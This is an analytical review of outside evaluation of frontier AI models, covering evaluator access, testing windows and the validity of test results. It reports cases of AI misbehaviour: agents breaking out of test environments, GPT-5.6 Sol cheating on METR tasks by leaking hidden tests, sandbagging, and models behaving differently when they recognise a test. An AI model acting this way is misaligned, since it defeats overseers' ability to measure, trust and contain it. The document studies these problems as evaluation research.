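The levels are partly meant to fill a gap in European rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but leaves the word largely undefined. The paper matches AL1 to the code's "best practice", AL2 to its "state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, though it accepts that others may read the code differently. It also argues that developers could offer AL2 now. That seems reasonable, since companies have already provided most of its elements at one time or another. The British and American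 testers, for instance, received details of safeguard designs, known weaknesses and the scores that filters assigned to inputs. But nobody has tested the same model at all three levels and counted the errors, so we don't yet know how much each higher level improves evaluations.

### Access to the company as well as the model

Even white-box access leaves out much of what happens inside a developer. Companies now run their strongest models as agents in their own systems. How dangerous that is depends on what the agents have permission to do and whether anyone notices when they misbehave. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluators need to work inside the company to examine this properly.

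Early trials support the argument. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, also found new flaws in OpenAI's monitoring but did not verify the repairs, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

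Working on site does not guarantee evaluators the access they need, though. METR and Redwood also spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they handed a lot of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, who found the agents' work often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

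The paper on embedded assessments therefore recommends giving evaluators more access, equal to that of employees who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers. This includes access to infrastructure, documents and staff. If evaluators ask for more, the developer should agree unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them that reason. METR similarly wrote in October 2026 that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question.

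### What access costs, and how to reduce the cost

Developers have good reasons to hesitate to give evaluators more access. An evaluator who knows how to defeat a filter has information that criminals would want. One with access to log-probabilities may work out parts of a model's design, and one with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely, but a single theft of a frontier model's weights would be extremely serious.

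Testing can also endanger people who aren't involved in it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests run by two outside partners.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) gives a more systematic list of the security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with Google's support, after consulting 39 experts. The list has seven categories: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. The last three can happen even with an honest evaluator, for example one with a poorly secured laptop.

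The RUSI framework rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure. The ratings are expert judgements, so they are more useful for deciding where to put controls than for predicting how often something will go wrong.

The framework's remedies come from ordinary computer security. Evaluators should get only the access their task requires, and only for as long as they need it. Developers should plan as if an intruder will get in at some point. The framework also assigns each control to the developer, the evaluator or both, which should make each side less likely to assume the other has dealt with a problem.

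Several technical measures can reduce the risk further. A developer can let evaluators run some grey-box and white-box tests through a controlled interface while the weights stay on its own servers. It can also record what each evaluator opens and issue accounts that expire automatically. Secure enclaves (protected computing environments) could in principle let evaluators run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but they are still inefficient for very large computations.

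Evaluators can also work on site instead of remotely. They may see sensitive material by accident, but the developer can supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they take out of the building. It can also vet them and require a cooling-off period before they join a competitor.

All of this takes staff time, often from the same few people who are trying to make the model safer. Developers can save some of it by appointing one person to handle evaluators' requests and by using standard contracts instead of negotiating each one from scratch.

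These proposals conflict on how much access evaluators should get. The RUSI framework includes "need-to-know" among its principles, whereas the embedded-assessment paper proposes giving evaluators whatever they ask for unless the developer can justify a refusal. Need-to-know works well when the question is clear in advance, but badly when evaluators are looking for problems nobody has thought of, because they can't explain why they need a record until they know what is in it. A sensible compromise is to let evaluators read widely on site but take very little material with them.

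### What OpenAI agreed to in November 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which builds tools for analysing the computations inside models.

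The post, which thezvi quotes at length, promises access to some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use. Depending on the task, these include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible. The four agreements differ considerably:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people inside OpenAI for four months; at first, selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and behaviour that monitors flagged |
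| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests may have missed | Checkpoints from that run, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within the run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site; selected models, the evaluations and their results, and safety case documents |
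| Goodfire | The internals of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own analysis platform |

Apollo's team will examine four claims that cover most of a model's life cycle. They concern the incentives in training, whether tests can provoke a model to undermine its developers, whether this has happened during staff use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the team may publicly explain the conditions it worked under and how they limited the results. Readers can then tell a thorough search that found nothing from one that OpenAI's restrictions cut short.

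METR's task is the closest to an open-ended search, but it covers only one training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The two have agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its review aims to understand how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). A follow-up of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would also look at how test results affect decisions to release a model.

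Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI brings a leading developer the kind of internal analysis that Charnock and colleagues classed as experimental in January. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some. Thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it provides less of an outside check than the other three.

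Critics say none of this amounts to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Thezvi mainly objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

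OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

The critics are right about Altman's promise, but whether the access is enough depends on the work each of the four is doing. Transluce can learn a lot about the quality of a set of tests from the tests, their results and the models. METR and Apollo are looking for problems that OpenAI may not know about, so the restrictions affect them more. Von Arx points out that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If OpenAI chooses which employees they meet, the evaluators are more likely to hear about problems the company has already recognised, which makes their search less independent of OpenAI's own.

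## When outside review takes place

Outsiders can review a model during training, before the developer's staff use it, before release, at fixed intervals or after an incident. An early review leaves the developer more freedom to act on the findings, but the evaluators see less of the finished product. Much outside testing happens shortly before release, and evaluators have often had only about a week for it.

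### What a developer can still change

During training, a developer can still change the data or the behaviour it rewards, or stop the run. OpenAI gave outside testers access to GPT-4o at roughly this stage in 2024. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, red-teamers had snapshots from different stages of training and safety work from early March, about two and a half months before the launch. However, later training can remove a flaw or add a new one, and the filters that will surround the public product may not exist yet.

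Before staff use, a developer can still decide which employees get the model, what it may do on company systems and who monitors it. OpenAI's own checks on Astra included an alignment test that could block staff use and a period of restricted use before more employees could have the model as a coding agent. Outside reviewers could examine the same risks at this point, but they would learn little about how well the eventual public safeguards work.

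Just before release, evaluators can test something close to the final product, and the developer can still strengthen safeguards, restrict access or delay the launch. But a problem that comes from the original training data is expensive to fix by then, and a launch date gives the company a reason to prefer small repairs.

Outside review can also take place between a limited release and a wider one. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a small set of trusted organisations on June 26, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that the non-profit measured the model's biological abilities before that date but tested its safeguards only afterwards. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI could still act on this result before a wider release, although the trusted organisations already had the model.

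Reviews at fixed intervals, such as every six months, don't depend on a launch date, so neither the developer nor the reviewers have to rush. They also suit things that several models share, such as security and monitoring. Their weakness is that developers now release models so quickly that some come out between reviews. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol in June, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Reviewers who came only in March and September would not have examined the first two until months after customers had them.

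After an incident, a developer can change only what happens next. The harm is already done, though investigators have a real failure to study.

### How long evaluators have had

Developers do not always disclose how long outsiders had with a model, so the table covers only models for which someone did. The entries up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from miclchen's compilation, which quotes system cards and METR's reports. An AI model did the research for the compilation, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results. SecureBio's reports give the dates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and NPR quotes SecureBio's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra.

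| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, "three weeks" according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing; first access 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | First access 7 days before release |
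| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days, starting November 13 |
| | CAISI | 1 week, including at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, April 2–9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days (6 calendar days) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17, 2026 | SecureBio | 19 days from first access to final report |

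These periods are not strictly comparable, because some measure how long testers had access to a model and others measure how long they worked on it. A team that receives a model seven days before launch may not have seven days to test it. The developers that published a figure may also be unrepresentative. Still, the table shows no steady improvement. METR had longer with GPT-5 than the British institute had with any of the three Claude models, all of which came later. Apollo Research also received Claude Opus 4.6 before release, but gave no formal assessment because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long to develop.

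The time between the end of testing and the release can be even shorter than the test. The British institute tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days, finishing on Thursday, November 20, at the earliest, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. Unless the testers reported problems during the test, Anthropic had at most one full working day to respond.

### SecureBio's four days with Astra

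OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand its safety testing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's cyber abilities before deployment. A spokesperson later told Fortune (2026) that the launch had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly to make sure the model was safe.

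OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days for its biology assessment. SecureBio reduced the scope of the assessment, but then received only four business days.

In that time, SecureBio tested the abilities of two versions of Astra, one of them helpful-only, and tested two more versions that had safeguards. It ran knowledge tests and agent tasks, measured refusals, and had its experts question the model by hand. Astra scored 57.8% on its virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. In another test, an agent has to get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders for dangerous sequences. One of Astra's answers was the first to earn full marks, but SecureBio's experts doubted its efficiency and reliability and could not determine whether it would work in practice. More days might not have resolved this, but it is a good reason to want more time for testing.

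OpenAI's system card reports these scores in its passage on SecureBio, but not how long the work took. The four-day figure comes from SecureBio, whose published principles commit it to stating its access window and saying publicly when access was inadequate.

Outside review of the next model went better. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates first access to October 26, its preliminary findings to October 30 and its final report to November 13, four days before release. In early testing with the outer filters off, the first version refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA-screening test, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied an updated version on November 6, which refused every request.

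The versions with full public safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would have been exposed only if someone got past the filters or had permission to use the model without them. But the episode shows that a modest amount of extra time can be enough to improve a model before launch. SecureBio found the weakness in its first week, OpenAI responded about a week later, and SecureBio still had time to check the result.

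### The 20-day benchmark

Two documents suggest how long these periods should be. The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, says that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially new systems. SecureBio had a fifth of 20 days with Astra, and even with GPT-6.2 Astra it had 15 weekdays between first access and final report.

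The agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it looks. Evaluators, including SecureBio, wrote AEF-1, so its figure partly reflects how much time they would like. Neither document is based on an experiment showing that testers catch flaws in 20 days that they would miss in 10. Both also use words such as "most" and "often", which allow exceptions for minor updates that need less time.

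The code has limited legal force. Signing it is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, while other companies must show this another way. The Act scheduled the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models to begin in August 2026. But NPR reports that EU law recommends outside evaluation without requiring it. A regulator reviewing a four-day test would therefore have to judge whether it was adequate for the risk.

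In August 2026 the Trump administration was still working out a process for reviewing powerful models before release. Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra* reported that the length of the review was among the unresolved questions.

### What more days would buy

A simple calculation shows why the difference between four days and 20 could matter. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a model has one serious flaw, and a team finds flaws like it at a constant rate of 0.1 per working day, which means an average search of ten days. The chance of finding it within *t* working days is then

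1 − e^(−0.1*t*)

A team has a 33% chance of finding the flaw in four days and an 86% chance in 20 days. Each extra day adds a little less than the one before, because the team is more likely to have found the flaw already.

Finding the flaw is not enough, though. Suppose that the developer needs five working days to repair it and test the repair, about as long as OpenAI took to supply SecureBio with the updated version of GPT-6.2 Astra. If the release date is fixed and the evaluators work right up to it, they can help only by finding the flaw at least five days earlier:

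| Working days between first access and release | Chance of finding the flaw before release | Chance of finding it in time for a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 0% |
| 10 | 63% | 39% |
| 15 | 78% | 63% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 25 | 92% | 86% |

The evaluators would have to start 25 working days before release to get the full benefit of a 20-day search. A developer that will postpone a launch can also act on a late finding, so a firm promise to wait might help as much as several extra days of testing.

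Real searches don't proceed at a constant rate, because evaluators first have to connect their tests to the model and fix whatever breaks. If that takes two days, a four-day window leaves two days of searching and the chance falls to 18%, while a 20-day window still gives 83%. The formula therefore overstates the chance most for short windows. A developer can partly make up for a short window by bringing in more people. A team that worked twice as fast would have a 55% chance in four days, although doubling the staff rarely doubles the speed.

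The rate also varies greatly between flaws. UK AISI's experts have found universal jailbreaks within minutes or hours, so a few days can be enough for some searches. A team may need much longer to look for rare misbehaviour, or to design a new experiment because the old ones no longer work.

Evaluators can do some of that design work before they receive the model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* describes a simulated company network that UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours, and the institute said this was the first time the test had been used. Evaluators who prepare can therefore learn a lot in a short window. But when a model beats their hardest test on the first attempt, they learn only that its ability is at least that high. No release window in the table is long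 enough to build a replacement on the same scale.

### Early checkpoints and late tests

Developers can give evaluators more time by sharing an earlier version of a model, but the results may not apply to the version they release. METR, for example, tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. If SecureBio had stopped work on October 30, its report on GPT-6.2 Astra would have described a weakness that OpenAI removed a week later. An early checkpoint might also pass a test that the released version would fail, which is a more dangerous error.

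SecureBio therefore asks for model versions as close as possible to the public release, with the same tools and safeguards. This makes its results more relevant but pushes its work closer to the launch date. UK AISI faced the same difficulty with the late fix to GPT-5.5's safeguards.

The most practical approach is to test twice. Evaluators can learn how a model works, measure its underlying abilities and look for weaknesses in an early version, then repeat the important tests on the launch candidate. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra roughly followed this pattern. It was easier than usual because all the versions shared a checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards. When the model itself changes between rounds, evaluators have to repeat more of their work, and the developer has to say clearly what changed.

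### Why the windows are short

Developers give evaluators little time partly because they finish the launch version late. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio received the updated launch candidates 11 days before release. To give SecureBio a full 20 business days with them, OpenAI would have had to leave a finished model unchanged for about a month. Charnock and colleagues add that long evaluations can interfere with release schedules.

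A company that delays releasing a model may lose customers to a rival that does not, and it may doubt that the delay makes anyone safer. Anthropic made a similar argument about pauses in February 2026, when it scaled back an earlier pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. According to Mint, the company warned that the overall result could be less safe if one developer stopped while less careful rivals kept releasing systems.

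Evaluators reply that the time they get reflects bargaining power more than technical need. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice of a pre-release test. He thinks this is too little and expects it to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said companies "can almost dictate terms" and called for laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. METR wants formal agreements that commit companies to providing access, which would at least let evaluators plan staffing and prepare tests in advance.

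The Astra case gives some support to both sides. OpenAI delayed the launch for safety reasons, so the schedule was not fixed. But there were only 18 full weekdays between its August 7 announcement and the September 3 release, so SecureBio could not have had 20 business days without a further delay. It could have had far more than four, though OpenAI was tightening its security during those weeks, which may have held up outside access.

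Developers could reduce the conflict without delaying every launch by a month. They could book evaluators when a training run starts and share an early version of the model as soon as it is useful to test. Neither step helps if evaluators find something serious on the last day and the company has already decided to release the model.

### Whether release is the right trigger

All these proposals still tie outside testing to a model's release date. METR challenged this approach in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, arguing that an AI agent used inside a company could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade and coerce people into helping it. Some of this could happen during training, before a test just ahead of release could catch it.

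A model's weights can also be stolen before launch, as soon as the developer saves them. OpenAI evidently took this risk seriously with Astra, since it encrypted the checkpoints and tightened access to them during development. METR compared the situation to research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society requires strong security long before anyone deploys the result. It also objected that companies can develop models in secret, which exposes the public to a risk it doesn't know about and hasn't agreed to.

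When METR published the essay, this argument was largely hypothetical. The incidents of 2026 made it much stronger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Claude models reached real outside systems from test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal off. Neither company was serving a customer at the time, so a review that covered only the public product would have missed the setting where the harm occurred.

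Evaluators who test only the public configuration of a model could greatly underestimate the risk from the same model inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup.

METR has since begun to test models at this earlier stage. Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report* describes METR's 2026 work on models that companies were still keeping secret and using only internally, including its red-teaming exercise at Anthropic.

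There are reasonable objections to moving all outside review earlier. A company can withdraw a model from its staff much more easily than from millions of customers, and many checkpoints never become products. Each additional outsider with access to an unreleased model also increases the risk of a leak. Release is still when strangers can first misuse a model on a large scale, and releasing open weights cannot be undone. METR's argument is therefore better read as a case for adding a second trigger for review alongside release. The start of wide staff use is a strong candidate, because a model can act on real systems from then on.

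### Review after an incident

METR also carried out the most prominent outside review after an incident. METR and Redwood Research documented the Hugging Face break-in, and in early October 2026 METR was investigating the Anthropic cases. It proposes reading transcripts of what the models did, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Studying the training conditions is especially useful because a developer that understands the cause can look for the same problem in its other models.

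Unlike evaluators who work before release, investigators of this kind already know a scenario in which the model misbehaved, so they don't have to guess at one. They can also examine what people did, such as who noticed a warning and how they responded, which no test of the model alone would reveal.

But they can only investigate what somebody has noticed. Fortune reports that OpenAI did not learn about the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened. A less obvious failure might never have been noticed, and the longer a company takes to notice, the more time its agents have to repeat the behaviour.

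The review also came too late to shape OpenAI's first response, which was to pause new model training for two weeks, add monitoring of its agents and isolate its test environments more strictly. Outside investigators can check whether such changes address the real cause only if they see enough. METR and Redwood had only limited access at OpenAI, and no law guaranteed them even that. Tom's Guide notes that the companies still have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate and what they can see, so a developer has a large say in how closely outsiders examine its own failures.

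## How to tell whether a test result is valid

However long evaluators have with a model, their result supports only the claim they designed the test to examine. A score depends on the model and also on the harness, the software around it that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and retries. In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI separates three kinds of claim and matches each to a harness:

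| Claim | Harness it needs | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do a certain kind of task | The best tools, prompts and budget that a capable user could reasonably give it | How it ranks against models that had a different setup |
| Safeguards: the protections hold against a certain kind of attacker | The strongest attack that such a person could mount within a stated budget | Whether they hold against someone with more skill or money |
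| Comparison: one model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a harness chosen in advance | The most that either model could do |

A test setup that supports one claim may not support another. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated network attacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a long task as the model's working record fills up. Testing without compaction could still give a fair comparison between two models, but it would underestimate what GPT-5.5 can do. METR accepts that trade-off when it measures time horizons, because it wants to compare models over the years. When it added tasks and moved to new testing software, it retested models under the new setup.

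The choice also matters when testing safeguards. To attack GPT-5.5, UK AISI's team used OpenAI's own coding agent to build a harness that inserted the same bypass into every exchange. Someone typing prompts by hand might have noticed the weakness without learning how much it exposed. But an unrealistically large attack budget makes a weakness look worse than it is.

The playbook does not settle how to test what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, and tests of a model's tendencies are the hardest to trust.

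### Results that understate a model

Low scores most often occur because testers did not get the model's best work. In UK AISI's simulated network attacks, performance improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Performance was still improving at the larger budget, so even that result was a lower bound on capability. Evaluators check for this problem by raising the budget until the score levels off, which is expensive. If it never levels off, they report that.

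A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 66.7% on UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks with one attempt per task and 90.5% with five. GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker would need ten attempts on average to succeed, which may cost little compared with the 20 hours of work an expert would need. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of each success alongside the success rate.

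Evaluators can also tune their prompts too much. If they adjust prompts until a model does well on certain questions and then report its score on those same questions, the score will be too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a joint guide from nine countries and the European Union, suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score.

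Refusals also lower capability scores, as GPT-6 Astra's laboratory test showed. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* compares Muse Spark with rival models but leaves Claude Opus 4.6 out of the tests of chemical and biological ability because it refused so often. CAISI avoided this problem with GPT-5.5 by switching to a version that refused less whenever the launch version refused.

Sometimes the task itself is faulty. A necessary file may be missing, or the grader may require a detail that the instructions omit. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on OpenAI's test of hateful content, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, a use its policies allow. The company also stopped using two other tests because of grading problems. Evaluators can find such faults by reading failed runs and by checking an automated grader against human judgements.

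A model may also perform badly because of how it is run. A hosting company might, for example, store the model's weights at lower precision or reduce the amount of text it can handle. The International Network recommends running a small trial first to check whether the scores roughly match those the developer has published.

Sandbagging is harder to rule out because the model would be lowering its score deliberately. Apollo Research tests for it by giving a model a reason to do badly and seeing whether its score falls. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a scenario in which high scores might lead the developer to remove the model's knowledge or block its release. The model still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly in one such test. A year earlier, that would have been good evidence that the model does not sandbag, but Apollo found something in its reasoning that complicates this conclusion.

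### Results that overstate a model

Contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material in training, can raise a score without any intent to deceive. MLE-bench uses data-science problems from public competitions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0 on it and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.7, while Meta's Muse Spark scored 15.8. Meta's staff read the transcripts and reported that both rivals seemed to be recalling winning solutions in some of the competitions. That may explain part of the gap, although Meta has an interest in explaining its model's lower score this way. Evaluators can test for contamination by asking a model for details of a task before it starts work, or by writing new tasks.

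Models also raise their scores by reward hacking, or cheating. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The scores alone could not reveal any cheating, but when METR's staff reviewed the successful runs, they found that the model had used shortcuts in some of them. Once METR stopped counting those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

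With the next major model but one, cheating made the measurement unusable. To see why, it helps to know how METR calculates a time horizon. It first finds out how long skilled people take to do each of a large set of software tasks. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person *t* hours:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. A six-hour horizon therefore means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person six hours, not that the model works for six hours.

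METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the secret tests were checking. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, and the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest.

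An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 24 hours. It solves three honestly, fails one and cheats on six. With *b* set to 1, the formula gives horizons close to METR's:

| How cheating runs count | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval) | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours (5–40) | 3 of 10 | 10 hours |
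| Not at all | 71 hours (13–11,400) | 3 of 4 | 72 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | 9 of 10 | 216 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes the estimate too low if the model could sometimes have solved the task honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating is sound only if they were otherwise like the rest, which is doubtful because a model may well cheat more on tasks it finds hard. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success credits the model with programming it didn't do.

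The highest figure, 270 hours, is also far longer than any of the tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The figure therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. In the example, raising the success rate from 75% to 90% moves the horizon from 72 hours to 216, and on ten tasks that rise is a difference of one or two results.

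METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement and warned that the amount of cheating can depend on how the prompts and tasks are worded. The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, but that takes time, and a model may find new loopholes.

METR still had to assess the risk. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores. The judgement seems reasonable, but OpenAI supplied those scores and also had the right to approve METR's report.

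Even a time horizon free of cheating needs careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalise mistakes. METR had already pointed out these differences. The benchmark can still be used to rank models that attempt the same tasks, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that it reveals almost nothing of substance. But an 11-hour horizon is no evidence that a model could do 11 hours of an employee's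 ordinary work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents results from METR's tests of public models and reports that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

Writing harder tasks would help but is expensive. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that each take 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, before anyone tested a model.

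### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, matters little when a test shows that a model has an ability. If a model writes a working exploit, it is able to do so whether or not it recognised the test. Evaluation awareness is a problem when evaluators look for bad behaviour and find none, because the model might still behave badly outside the test.

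Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 included an incentive to underperform, because high scores might have unwelcome consequences. This complicated the result, since the incentive also revealed to the model that it was being tested. Apollo read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with 0% in the same test without the incentive. Some of the reasoning called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval".

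The model made mistakes in only 0.4% of the samples. Even if every mistake fell among the 48% with no clear sign that it was aware of being tested, it answered more than 99% of those samples correctly. The result is therefore still somewhat reassuring, unless the model also suspected a test in those samples without writing it down.

A model can recognize that it is being tested without saying so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Anthropic examined the internal activations of Claude Mythos Preview for signs of this awareness. Anthropic found unstated awareness in 6.5% of cases and stated awareness in 0.8%. A fall in stated awareness could therefore mean that a model is less aware, or only that it says so less often. Across all of Apollo's tests, the rate of stated awareness rose from 11.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex to 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5,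 but was lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a passage that Forkast quotes, Apollo warned that the rate might have fallen because "this awareness is less visible to evaluators".

The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on an older model, o3. The researchers edited o3's reasoning and counted how often it then took covert actions, such as hiding something from its user. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation.

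Meta's results for Muse Spark are less alarming. Apollo had found more evaluation awareness in this model than in any it had tested before, so Meta looked for it in its own alignment tests. An AI classifier read the model's reasoning and found suspicion of a test in an average of 17.6% of samples on public benchmarks, but only 1.0% on internal tests that nobody had discussed publicly. (Meta's summary gives slightly different figures, 19.8% and 2.0%.)

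One benchmark accounts for much of this gap. Muse Spark showed suspicion in almost 36% of samples on both versions of DeceptionBench, in which models are asked to help deceive people. The other four public tests average about 8.6%, which is still well above the internal figure. Meta could not tell whether this was because the training data included material about the public tests or because the internal tests looked more realistic.

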